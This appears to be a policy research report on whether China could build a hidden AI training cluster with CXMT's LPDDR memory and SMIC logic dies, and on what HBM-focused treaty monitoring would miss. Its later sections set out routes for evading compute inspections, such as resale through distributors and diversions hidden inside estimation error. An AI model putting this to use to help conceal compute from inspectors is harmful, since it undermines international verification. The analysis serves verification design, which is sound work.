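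Memory makers are also trying to avoid the bandwidth limit by putting simple arithmetic circuits inside the memory. Samsung says its LPDDR5X with this feature is more than twice as fast in AI inference as ordinary LPDDR5X, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, are sceptical because software would have to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact, which they have found too difficult for large language models in data centres.

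### What tests have found

The best measurements of accelerators without HBM come from *HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, first measured how much of its HBM bandwidth an Nvidia A100 uses during prefill. With a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, 97 percent of the bandwidth was idle. The A100's five HBM2E stacks have a combined maximum of 2.3 TB/s, so it was using less than 75 GB/s on average. A single LPDDR5X package from CXMT could supply that much, although a newer accelerator with faster arithmetic would need several times more.

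They then compared an A100 with four Blackhole cards from the chip designer Tenstorrent, which use GDDR, the memory of graphics cards. On prompts of up to about 4,000 tokens, the four cards processed a model with 32 billion weights 1.33 to 1.38 times as fast as the A100. At about 16,000 tokens, the A100 was faster by less than 7 percent. Each Tenstorrent card costs roughly $1,300, about a tenth of the price of an A100 by the researchers' estimate.

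These results support using slower memory for prefill, but the comparison is with the A100, a 2020 chip that is easier to beat than an H100. CXMT also lists no GDDR among its products, so a Chinese design would have to get similar bandwidth from LPDDR or DDR5.

The tests also confirm that GDDR cards are weak at generating answers (decode). Wei and colleagues say the cards have too little bandwidth to handle decode alone, and their full system passed each request to an A100 for that phase. This mixed system handled up to 3.2 times as many requests as rival arrangements with the same deadlines. But on the smallest of the four models, which had to write long answers to short prompts, two A100s did almost twice as well as the mixed system, because one A100 could process such short prompts faster than the four GDDR cards.

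Nvidia has also designed products without HBM. Wei and colleagues list its L4, L40 and announced Rubin CPX as GDDR accelerators. The largest AI chip company therefore seems to find slower memory good enough for some products, so using it is not only a workaround for companies that cannot buy HBM.

### What this means for training

Training, like prefill, processes whole sequences of text at once, so the chip does many operations with each weight every time it reads it. But during training the chip must also store intermediate results as it processes the text, read them back to calculate how each weight should change, and then rewrite every weight. Some of these steps move many bytes for little arithmetic, which lowers the average number of operations per byte.

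Suppose a hypothetical training run averages 400 operations for each byte moved to or from memory. The 950DT has the same logic dies as the 950PR but 4 TB/s of bandwidth, so it needs only 250 operations per byte to run at full speed, and this run would meet that threshold. The 950PR would reach 1.6 × 400 = 640 trillion operations a second, or 64 percent of its peak. The same dies with only eight LPDDR5X packages would reach 27 percent. To match a cluster of 950DTs, a developer could use about 1.6 times as many 950PRs, or nearly four times as many chips of the LPDDR5X design, which is the cheapest.

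Chinese chips that cannot match Nvidia's arithmetic speed also need less memory bandwidth to keep busy, so slow memory is less of a handicap for them. Epoch AI puts the 950's arithmetic speed at about half that of an H100, and the 950PR has about half an H100's bandwidth. On paper, the two chips therefore need almost the same number of operations per byte to run at full speed, roughly 600 in 8-bit arithmetic.

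Using more chips creates a different problem, because they have to exchange data. Chips that split a model between them pass partial results to one another for every layer, and chips that process different text combine their corrections to the weights. According to Epoch AI, training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, and at that scale the arithmetic units spend more time waiting for data.

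Low memory bandwidth also slows communication between chips, because much of the arriving data has to pass through local memory. Peddie, in *Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor*, reports that the 950DT's links to other chips have a bandwidth of 2 TB/s. If the 950PR has the same links, they are faster than its memory. Large memory capacity reduces communication, because a model can be spread over fewer chips.

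Huawei has more experience than most companies with connecting weak chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system joins 72 GPUs in one rack. Epoch AI considers connecting chips the area where Huawei is most competitive with Nvidia. Huawei's published plans for the Ascend 950 include groups of 8,192 chips, with up to 64 groups connected together.

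Reinforcement learning, which developers now use to improve models after initial training, depends heavily on decode because the model must generate large amounts of its own text. An LPDDR cluster would be slow at this work for the same reason it is slow at answering users. But the tasks can run in parallel and offline, and Ma and Patterson note that offline work does not need low latency.

### Chinese accelerators without HBM

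Reports from 2026 describe three Chinese accelerators that seem to do without conventional HBM. The table adds the 950DT for comparison.

| Chip | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Stated use | Maker of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | HiBL 1.0, probably similar to LPDDR | 128 GB (112 GB on the Atlas 350 card) | 1.6 TB/s | Prefill | Undisclosed, possibly CXMT |
| Axera AX8860P | LPDDR5X | No figure found | No figure found | Inference | No information found |
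| DFSX DF1000 | DRAM bonded directly to the logic die | No figure found | 6.4 TB/s claimed | Training and inference | No information found |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | HiZQ 2.0, a form of HBM | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | Training and decode | Undisclosed |

The 950PR matters most because Huawei is making so many of them. Epoch AI cites a Tom's Hardware report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 in 2026, half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Epoch expects. Those 750,000 would equal about 380,000 H100s in total arithmetic speed, but they would do less useful work because of their memory and Huawei's less mature software.

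The 950PR's memory type is uncertain. Huawei calls the chip's memory, HiBL 1.0, a type of HBM, and Tom's Hardware says the Atlas 350, Huawei's card with this chip, has HBM. Epoch AI thinks the memory is probably closer to LPDDR. In an image said to show the chip, what look like memory modules are too far from the compute dies to be HBM. Huawei also began mass production in early 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR. Epoch also thinks CXMT may have designed a custom product for Huawei.

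The published specifications fit a custom design. The 950PR has 12.5 GB/s of bandwidth per gigabyte of capacity, which puts it between ordinary LPDDR and HBM. Cadence's example LPDDR5X design has about 5 GB/s per gigabyte, and a 24 GB stack of HBM3 has 34. The 950PR's total bandwidth is close to the Cadence design's 1.5 TB/s. These figures are compatible with Epoch's theory but do not prove it, and they do not show who made the memory.

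Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that CXMT has supplied HBM samples to Huawei. This shows that the two companies work together on memory, but it is only weak evidence that CXMT also makes HiBL.

The AX8860P is the clearest example of an accelerator that uses ordinary LPDDR5X. Tom's Hardware describes it as an inference chip in the MaixStation, a small computer from the Chinese company Sipeed, so it provides little evidence about large clusters.

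DFSX, a Chinese chip designer, makes the boldest claims. Mujtaba (2026), in *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech*, reports that the company bonds DRAM wafers directly to logic made on a 14 nm process, which allows far more connections than a circuit board could. DFSX says that the DF1000 has a domestic supply chain, software for training large models across many chips, and 6.4 TB/s of bandwidth, nearly twice that of an H100. The figures come from the company's own presentation, and no independent test supports them. The design would also need specially made DRAM, so CXMT could not supply it by diverting LPDDR5X packages from its phone customers.

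None of the three is documented to have trained a large model. Huawei recommends a different chip for training, Axera's is for inference, and DFSX has announced the capability but published no results. No public teardown identifies CXMT memory in any of them. Before the 950 series, Huawei used foreign HBM. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found HBM stacks from Samsung and SK Hynix.

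### Do training chips still need HBM?

Many analysts think high-performance AI accelerators need HBM. Tom's Hardware accepts that inference hardware can use LPDDR5X but writes that training-class accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascends, still need HBM. AI Frontiers calls HBM "effectively mandatory" for high-performance AI accelerators and argues that chipmakers using older HBM end up with inferior products, however fast their processors are.

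The behaviour of Chinese companies supports this view, since they would have little reason to pursue HBM as they do if LPDDR were just as good. Huawei could put the 950PR's memory in all its 950s, but it reserves its scarce HBM for the version sold for training. CXMT is starting production of HBM3E even though it has to discard or rework most of what it makes. Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for smuggled HBM stacks.

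But these are commercial decisions. A company that sells accelerators has to care about speed, electricity bills and how its product compares with Nvidia's. A state that wanted to train a model in secret could accept a slower run or a larger cluster. People who say accelerators "need" HBM usually mean that a chip without it would be uncompetitive, not that it would be unable to train a model.

At 2026 prices, even the commercial case for HBM is weaker than it looks. The 950PR sold for a little over 80,000 yuan in September, according to The Standard, while Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 for the 950DT. The two chips have the same logic dies, so for the price of one 950DT a buyer could get three 950PRs, with three times the arithmetic speed and more total bandwidth (4.8 TB/s versus 4). The buyer would also need more power and networking equipment, and software that could split the work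 efficiently. These prices also reflect a shortage, and HBM would regain some of its advantage if they fell.

HBM matters more for decode than for ordinary training. A cluster serving millions of users quickly, or generating huge amounts of text for reinforcement learning, would need far more accelerators if they used LPDDR. LPDDR's disadvantage is much smaller in training, because large matrix multiplications leave a lot of bandwidth unused.

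The 950PR probably makes the first premise true for inference, and likely for training too if its owner accepts a penalty. The size of that penalty is the main unknown, because the calculations above rely on peak speeds and an invented ratio of operations to bytes, and Wei and colleagues tested only inference, on models of up to 32 billion weights. A published training run on several thousand 950PRs would be much better evidence. A teardown could show whether their memory comes from CXMT.

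## How much of CXMT's output would a hidden cluster take, and what else would it need?

Memory for a hidden cluster would take a small share of CXMT's output. Giving each of 100,000 accelerators as much memory as Huawei's Ascend 950PR would use less than 3 percent of the wafers CXMT processes in a month, and memory for their servers would use another 5 or 6 percent. The cluster would also need logic dies, whose supply is much smaller but probably sufficient for a cluster of this size. Analysts disagree about whether logic dies or HBM limit China's total output of accelerators.

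### Memory for 100,000 accelerators

The calculation needs seven inputs, and some of them are guesses.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000 | Chosen as an example |
| Memory per accelerator | 128 GB | Capacity of the 950PR, from Epoch AI |
| Memory per die | 2 GB | CXMT's 16-gigabit dies |
| Area of a die | 67 mm² | Hartware's figure for CXMT's DDR5 die on G4 |
| Complete dies per wafer | 970 | Calculated from the area |
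| Yield | 80% | Assumed, since CXMT publishes no figure |
| CXMT's output | 300,000 wafers a month | Tom's Hardware's estimate for late 2026 |

At these values, one wafer gives 970 × 0.80 = 776 working dies, which hold 1,552 GB, or about 1.5 terabytes (TB). The cluster needs 100,000 × 128 = 12.8 million GB, so it takes about 8,200 wafers, or 2.7 percent of one month's output. A million phones with 12 GB each hold about as much memory.

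An accelerator needs enough memory dies to deliver data quickly, as well as to hold it. An LPDDR5X die has 16 data lines, so at CXMT's top speed of 10.667 Gb/s per line it supplies 21.3 GB/s. Matching an H100's 3,350 GB/s would take 157 dies. For 100,000 accelerators, that is 15.7 million dies, or about 20,200 wafers, which is 6.7 percent of CXMT's monthly output.

This larger figure is more than a sensible design would use. A conventional processor lacks the edge space to connect so many dies, and the 950's logic does only about half as much arithmetic as an H100, so it has less use for the full bandwidth. The 128 GB version is also less short of bandwidth than it looks. If each of its 64 dies had its own data lines, together they would deliver 1,365 GB/s, about 85 percent of the 950PR's bandwidth.

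The die size is the weakest published input because it comes from a DDR5 chip, and there seems to be no public measurement of CXMT's LPDDR5X die. If that die were 80 mm², a wafer would hold about 810 of them, and the estimate would rise from 8,200 wafers to 9,900.

### How far the result moves

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Wafers | Share of one month |
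|---|---|---|
| None | 8,200 | 2.7% |
| Yield of 60% | 11,000 | 3.7% |
| Yield of 90% | 7,300 | 2.4% |
| Die of 80 mm² | 9,900 | 3.3% |
| G5 process, with 50% more memory per wafer | 5,500 | 1.8% |
| 192 GB per accelerator | 12,400 | 4.1% |
| 576 GB per accelerator | 37,100 | 12.4% |
| Enough dies to match an H100's bandwidth | 20,200 | 6.7% |
| 10,000 accelerators | 820 | 0.3% |
| 1 million accelerators | 82,500 | 27% |

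The share of CXMT's output that a hidden cluster would take depends mostly on the size of the cluster, then on the amount of memory on each accelerator. Yield and die size matter little. The 576 GB row comes from Cadence's example design.

The accelerators also sit in servers whose ordinary processors have their own memory, normally DDR5. These processors load and prepare the training data and hold copies of the model while the system saves them. Server designs vary, but if eight accelerators share a server with 2 TB of DDR5, or about 256 GB each, this memory adds 16,500 wafers, twice as many as the accelerators need. The total is then 24,700 wafers, or 8.2 percent of a month's output. A cluster with HBM accelerators would need the same server memory. A state could also take this memory from existing servers or buy it abroad.

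Combining the unfavourable assumptions gives a rough upper limit of about 54,000 wafers for the cluster. This assumes a 60 percent yield, an 80 mm² LPDDR5X die and, for each accelerator, enough dies to match an H100's bandwidth plus 256 GB of server memory. The total is 18 percent of CXMT's monthly output but only 1.5 percent of its annual output, and a builder could collect the memory gradually.

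CXMT would have to divert those wafers from paying customers. Its president, Cao Kanyu, said in November 2026 that the company had signed long-term supply agreements with several major buyers, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. During a shortage, somebody would notice if a tenth of a month's deliveries went missing from one customer's order, but the same amount spread over a year and many customers would be hard to tell from ordinary variation in yield.

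HBM would take far more of CXMT's capacity than LPDDR. It gives less than a third as many bits per wafer, so 12.8 million GB would take at least 25,000 wafers, most of one month's supply at the 30,000 wafers a month that Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to devote to HBM by the end of 2026. They put the yield of CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 at about 35 percent for the wafers and 70 percent for the stacking, or 25 percent overall. LPDDR uses CXMT's existing lines and needs no stacking of this kind.

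For comparison, the 750,000 950PR chips that Huawei planned to ship in its declared business in 2026 would take about 62,000 wafers, or 1.7 percent of CXMT's annual output, if they all carried ordinary 16-gigabit dies from CXMT.

### Logic dies from Chinese fabs

A hidden cluster also needs processors from sources that inspectors do not track. The most obvious Chinese source is SMIC, which makes logic dies for Huawei and other designers. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) calls SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry, meaning a contract chipmaker whose process roughly matches the one TSMC began selling in 2018.

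The best public estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity is more than a year old. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put it at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative.

Turning wafers into accelerators takes a few more assumptions:

1. The Ascend 950 has two compute dies of about 400 mm² each, according to Epoch AI. A wafer holds about 143 dies of that size.
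2. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, and yield falls exponentially with area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70 percent. With the same density of defects, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of 12 percent. The same formula gives about 35 percent for a 400 mm² die, or 50 working dies per wafer.
3. Some packages fail during assembly. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of Huawei's earlier Ascends survived this step.

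On these assumptions, a wafer yields about 20 finished accelerators, so 100,000 accelerators need 5,000 wafers. That is 8 percent of a month's output at 60,000 wafers a month, three times the share of CXMT's output needed for the accelerators' memory. If the yield were only 20 percent, the cluster would need about 8,700 wafers, or 15 percent of a month's output. SMIC does not publish its yields, and the 70 percent used for the 5,000-wafer figure is only Epoch AI's illustration.

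The resulting cluster would match about 50,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. Matching 100,000 would take twice as many chips, or 10,000 logic wafers and 16,500 memory wafers, not counting the servers.

SMIC may not remain the only source. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a Reuters report that Huali Microelectronics was preparing a 7 nm line in Shanghai. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Huawei was also building its own fabs, and cited reports that those fabs could together outproduce SMIC by 2026. That forecast looks too optimistic, since Epoch AI still expects Huawei's Ascend 950 to depend heavily on SMIC.

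### Huawei's output, stockpiles and imports

A state could also take finished accelerators from Huawei. The highest estimates of how many it makes have been roughly 2.5 to 5 times the lowest:

- For 2024, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives a reported 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues give 507,000 Ascends of all types.
- For 2025, the House committee repeats an estimate by US officials of no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues and Epoch AI both give about 800,000.
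- For 2026, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast about 300,000. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million.

Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to the market researcher IDC (reported by Global Times, citing Reuters). This supports Epoch AI's figure and rules out the forecast of 300,000 for the year. The US officials may have counted only chips with newly made Chinese dies, while the higher figures for 2025 include many chips with TSMC dies.

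| Source of processors | Estimated supply | Share needed for 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's advanced wafers | 60,000 a month in 2026 | 8% of one month |
| All Huawei Ascends | 1.5 million in 2026 | 7% |
| Ascend 950PR alone | 750,000 in 2026 | 13% |
| Huawei's dies from TSMC | 2.9 million, mostly used | 7% |
| Nvidia H20s in China | About 1 million in early 2025 | 10% |
| Nvidia H200s cleared for Chinese buyers | Over 400,000 in 2026 | 25% |

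The TSMC dies came through Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as if for its own products and passed them to Huawei. An Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 100,000 accelerators would need 200,000 dies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the middle of 2026, and Epoch AI also models it as used up within the year. A government that wanted a reserve could have set aside those 200,000 dies, 7 percent of the stockpile, but there is no public evidence that it did.

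These dies would not help a builder who had only LPDDR, because a logic die's circuits connect to a particular kind of memory, and Huawei designed the 910 series for HBM. The 950 is more flexible, since the 950PR and 950DT use the same compute dies with different memory.

Leaving out HBM also makes it easier to order logic dies abroad. US rules allow a Chinese designer that is not on the Commerce Department's approved list to buy 14 or 16 nm chips from foreign foundries if each chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or has no HBM and stays under a separate limit. The House committee calls this a "fundamental flaw" and warns that a designer could avoid HBM to get around the performance limits on AI chips. But the designer would have to use a foundry such as TSMC, which an agreement's inspectors would probably be watching.

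A cluster built with imported accelerators would not need CXMT, because the accelerators come with HBM already attached. IFP, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that China already had about 1 million of Nvidia's H20s and that Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million more. Washington told Nvidia shortly afterwards that the exports broke its supercomputer rules. The House committee reports that in 2026 Beijing approved purchases of the more powerful H200 by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, possibly more than 400,000 of them. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped to China in the first half of the year, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier.

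Sellers have records of these chips, but the records may not show where the chips are now. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, with 1.12 million attributed to China and another 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. A cluster of 100,000 would be about 3 percent of that last group. Diverting existing chips may therefore be easier than making new ones in secret, and only the servers would need Chinese memory.

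### Is HBM or logic the bottleneck?

Analysts have disagreed since 2025 about whether HBM or logic limits Chinese accelerator production. If HBM is the limit, LPDDR would let Huawei turn unused logic capacity into more accelerators. If logic is the limit, more memory would add little, and a hidden cluster would have to take processors from someone else.

| Source | Date | What limits output | Main numbers |
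|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, Kourabi and colleagues | September 2025 | HBM | About 300,000 Ascends in 2026, but over 5 million with enough HBM |
| Tom's Hardware | December 2025 | Both | Over 1 million accelerators from two companies in 2026 |
| Liang and Li | July 2026 | 7 nm capacity | 15 chipmakers competing for SMIC's wafers |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | HBM until about 2028 | 240,000 of 1.5 million Ascends use Chinese HBM |
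| Zhao Haijun of SMIC | November 2026 | Both until mid-2028, then probably logic | No production figures |

Without foreign supplies, HBM appears to limit how many Ascend accelerators Huawei can make. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025, rather than the expected 805,000, if HBM had been available for every logic die. That implies enough unused logic dies for about 370,000 accelerators. They also noted that Chinese trade negotiators had asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not to restore access to TSMC or lithography machines. This suggests that HBM is the more pressing shortage, although the negotiators may have asked for what they thought they could get.

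The estimate of the logic supply seems too high. At the yields assumed above, 5 million 910Cs would need roughly 880,000 wafers, more than the 720,000 that SMIC could process in a year at 60,000 a month. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm², so its yield would be only about 18 percent. The estimate must rest on much better yields, a large contribution from Huawei's own fabs, or both. The same number of 950s, which have smaller dies, would take about 250,000 wafers, or 35 percent of SMIC's capacity.

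Their forecast for 2026 also failed. They dismissed LPDDR and GDDR as unsuitable for leading language models that rely on reinforcement learning, and for running models at large scale. Yet within about six months Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR, which accounts for half of its expected 2026 output. According to Epoch AI, another 430,000 accelerators use leftover or smuggled HBM from earlier years. So HBM was scarce, as they said, but cheaper memory let Huawei keep much of its logic capacity in use.

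The evidence for a logic bottleneck is less direct. In a DIGITIMES commentary, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) call SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips, but they leave HBM out of the comparison. James reports that SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices, but most of its lines make older kinds of chips, so these figures are weak evidence about the 7 nm lines. The House committee writes that SMIC has "yet to produce advanced logic chips at production volume". This is hard to reconcile with Huawei's shipments unless the committee means something more advanced than 7 nm.

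Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* treats both parts as major bottlenecks. Huawei has not settled the question either. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the company admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand.

The 950PR is the best test of whether HBM is the only limit on Huawei's chip production, because it doesn't use conventional HBM. If HBM were the only limit, Huawei should be able to make more of this chip until it ran out of logic dies or customers. It planned 750,000 for 2026, although the calculation above suggests that SMIC could have supplied dies for many more. Customers may not want more of a chip meant mainly for processing prompts, Huawei may not be able to get more of SMIC's wafers, or yields may be worse than Epoch AI's example implies.

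The two sides may be describing different SMIC customers. At the yields used above, Huawei's 2026 Ascends would take at most about 130,000 wafers, or 18 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity. Much of the rest goes to other AI chip designers and to phone chips, which are smaller and therefore more profitable on a process with many defects. A small designer could find SMIC full and see logic as the bottleneck, while Huawei, which has more influence over SMIC, would run short of HBM first.

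Patel, Kourabi and colleagues note that China could also reassign SMIC's advanced lines from phones to AI, because Xiaomi and Oppo can still have phone chips made at TSMC. If SMIC gave 20,000 wafers a month to the 950, it could supply about 4.8 million accelerators a year. The accelerators' own memory would take 11 percent of CXMT's annual output. Adding server memory would raise the share to 33 percent and cause serious shortages of phones and PCs, so memory supply would matter again at this scale, even without HBM.

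The bottleneck may shift from memory to computing chips after 2026. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to grow enough by 2028 that the weakness of each chip will increasingly hold Huawei back. It adds that SMIC's wafer output could become the limit if more logic is paired with each gigabyte of memory. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, expects a severe shortage of chipmaking capacity until the middle or second half of 2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*. After that, he thinks AI memory supply may roughly match demand while computing chips stay scarce. SMIC benefits when customers expect its products to stay scarce, but Zhao and Epoch AI agree on the direction of change.

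This dispute matters less for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators than for China's total output. The cluster would need a few thousand logic wafers, and a government could take them from phones or other AI companies no matter which part was scarce. That would leave fewer chips for declared uses. A cluster of 1 million would need about 50,000 logic wafers, or 7 percent of a year's capacity. At that size, the state would be competing with its own AI industry for processors, whatever memory it chose.

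### Networking, software and power

The accelerators also need chips to connect them. Huawei plans groups of 8,192 accelerators, so 100,000 would fill about 12 groups, with a further network between them. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues believe that TSMC made Huawei's networking switches and server processors through shell companies, and that Huawei was stockpiling the switches. If that supply stopped, SMIC would have to make these parts too, leaving fewer wafers for accelerators.

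Software could be a bigger obstacle than any of the parts. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. That was before the Ascend 950, and Huawei has since made its chips easier to program, but a secret project would find it harder to get such help.

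Power should be easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s implies about 50 megawatts for this cluster if its chips were as efficient as Nvidia's. They are probably less efficient, so 100 megawatts is a safer guess. Patel and colleagues wrote in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (2024) that China had numerous substations of several gigawatts, built for aluminium mills, that it could convert to data centres in less than six months. A 100-megawatt cluster would use about 5 percent of a 2-gigawatt substation's capacity.

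## If monitors watched only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, what would they miss?

Monitors who counted only the HBM made by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would miss every accelerator that runs on ordinary DRAM or Chinese HBM. Those accelerators make up about two-thirds of Huawei's expected output in 2026. The main proposals for tracking chip production would also follow logic dies. But if a builder used CXMT's memory, inspectors would have only the logic dies to count, and SMIC makes those inside China.

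### What the proposals would monitor

Article VI of the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have inspectors follow each new AI chip until its owner installed it in a declared facility, and would require member states to prevent "unmonitored supply chains" from forming. Monitoring would cover the fabrication of HBM and logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly, and the commentary adds EUV lithography machines. A plant that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

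Scher and colleagues concede that China has its own emerging supply chain and claim only that monitoring "existing" production is feasible. The passage does not mention CXMT.

Scher and colleagues also expect inspectors to recognise an AI chip by its large amount of HBM and its matrix-multiplication circuits, "among other factors". Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably uses memory closer to LPDDR, so it would match this description on its circuits but not on its memory. They call their description a snapshot and expect chip designs to change.

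The draft's legal definition is broader, covering chips designed mainly for AI and possibly other hardware that could be adapted for it. It doesn't mention HBM. The size limit for undeclared clusters would even work against LPDDR designs, because a cluster needs monitoring if it exceeds either 16 H100s in computing speed or 1,280 GB in accelerator memory. It would take 32 of Huawei's 950PRs to pass the speed limit, but only 11 to pass the memory limit, because each has 128 GB. The memory limit helps only if inspectors know the chips exist.

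CXMT's commodity memory would be largely exempt. The draft defines an advanced computer chip as one made on a 28 nm process or better, which presumably includes CXMT's DRAM. But Article VI restricts sales of advanced chips within or between member states only if they are AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on HBM more explicitly. They write that "only three firms" produce it, and give this as one reason production tracking should be sufficient "as of today". That count was already out of date when they published in July 2026, because CXMT was making some HBM. They do not mention CXMT in their argument about production tracking. AI Frontiers' figure of 97 percent for the three companies is more accurate.

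They concede that secret fabs are likely to become feasible as AI development needs less computing power, though not in the next few years. They also assume that each government carries out the controls properly, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other. That leaves out the main difficulty with CXMT, whose fabs are publicly known but controlled by the state that inspectors would be checking.

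Scher and Thiergart define AI chips by the performance criteria in US export controls, so their system would still cover an accelerator that used LPDDR instead of HBM. They warn that tracking works only as long as no "alternative chip production pathways" become viable, but one already seems viable, judging by Huawei's 950PR.

### Following an accelerator from fab to data centre

The table compares how two versions of monitoring would treat an accelerator that uses CXMT's LPDDR5X. The first has inspectors only at the three big HBM makers. The second applies Article VI in full, with inspectors at the Chinese plants it covers.

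| Step | Inspectors at the three HBM makers only | Article VI, with inspectors in China |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT makes the memory dies | Miss it | Miss it, because the article covers HBM but not other DRAM |
| Distributors resell the memory | Miss it | Miss it |
| SMIC makes the logic dies | Miss it | See it |
| A packaging plant joins and tests the logic dies | Miss it | See it |
| An electronics plant adds the memory and builds servers | Miss it | See it if China has declared the plant |
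| The owner installs the servers | Miss it | See it if they have followed the logic dies |

The full version of Article VI would therefore catch the accelerator at SMIC, as long as SMIC's declarations were honest or inspectors could check them. Inspectors would not need to know what memory the chip would use.

With HBM, inspectors can count logic dies at the foundry and, independently, HBM stacks at the memory makers. If China's declared accelerators used far fewer stacks than it had bought, inspectors would ask where the rest went. The Chinese government does not control the records of the three HBM makers, but it could influence both counts if the accelerators used CXMT's memory.

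Using LPDDR instead of HBM also removes a convenient place to inspect. HBM stacks must be joined to logic dies at a specialised packaging plant, but LPDDR packages can go on an ordinary circuit board, which many more factories can assemble. Watching EUV machines would not help either, because SMIC and CXMT make their chips without them.

A count of foreign HBM would miss at least 66 percent of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects for 2026. Of these, 750,000 are 950PRs and 240,000 have Chinese HBM. The count could cover the other 510,000 only if inspectors also knew about the old stockpiles of foreign stacks. Huawei sells these accelerators openly and market researchers count them, but someone who knew only the HBM figures would still greatly underestimate how much AI hardware China was adding.

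### SK Hynix's fab in Wuxi

SK Hynix, one of the three monitored companies, makes ordinary DRAM at a large fab in Wuxi, China. Inspectors counting HBM stacks would have no reason to go there.

If monitors asked SK Hynix for records of all its DRAM, they would get a foreign company's count of the chips and the first buyer of each shipment. But a Chinese phone maker or distributor could pass the chips on, and SK Hynix might never find out.

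The Chinese government could also seize the fab. SK Hynix would know immediately, and the fab would lose its owner's engineers and probably its supply of foreign parts. Seizure is therefore a poor way to equip a cluster in secret, though it might make sense for a government that had decided to leave an agreement openly.

A builder could also buy foreign memory on the open market. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron earned 88 percent of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and their LPDDR is widely used in phones. Inspectors at their HBM lines would not notice an order for a million phones' worth of LPDDR, which is about what 100,000 accelerators need. Buying from CXMT would better suit a state that wants secrecy, because no foreign company would have a record of the sale.

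### What outsiders know about CXMT

There is a lot of public information about CXMT, and its stock-market listing in July 2026 added more.

| Evidence | What outsiders can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stock-exchange filings | Number of fabs, revenue, profit, product families, share of sales to the largest direct customers | Yields, gigabytes shipped, who buys from distributors |
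| Market trackers | Share of world DRAM revenue, about 9 percent in the third quarter of 2026 | Gigabytes shipped, because prices change so much |
| Chip teardowns | Cell size, density and process of a chip on sale | How many of these chips CXMT makes, and what is inside products nobody can buy |
| Satellite images | New buildings, construction progress, floor area | Which machines are inside and what they make |
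| Foreign customers | Quality, speed and price of the memory they test or buy | What CXMT sells to everyone else |
| Foreign toolmakers | Machines sold and where they delivered them | Chinese machines, and any that a fab has since moved |

None of this shows where the chips from a given wafer end up. The filings come closest, but CXMT sells mainly through distributors, so its customer list may not include the final user. A teardown can prove that a particular phone or memory module contains CXMT's chips, but others from the same wafer could still have gone into a military building.

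The money would not stand out either. At CXMT's average revenue per wafer in the first nine months of 2026, memory for 100,000 accelerators and their servers would cost roughly 2.5 billion yuan, or about 0.7 percent of CXMT's annual sales. Several distributors could split the order.

Public estimates of CXMT's capacity are also too imprecise to reveal a diversion of this size. For the end of 2025, Citrini estimates 240,000 wafers a month and SemiAnalysis estimates 265,000. They differ partly because they counted different things. The gap of 25,000 wafers a month is slightly more than the 24,700 wafers the whole cluster would need in total. Over a year, that gap would cover the memory for about 1.2 million accelerators and their servers.

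Yield adds more uncertainty. If an outsider assumed CXMT's yield was 80 percent and it was really 85, the estimate would be too low by about 97 GB per wafer, or 29 million GB a month. That monthly error is more than twice the accelerators' total memory of 12.8 million GB, so it could hide all of that memory. Published estimates of CXMT's yield differ by more than five percentage points.

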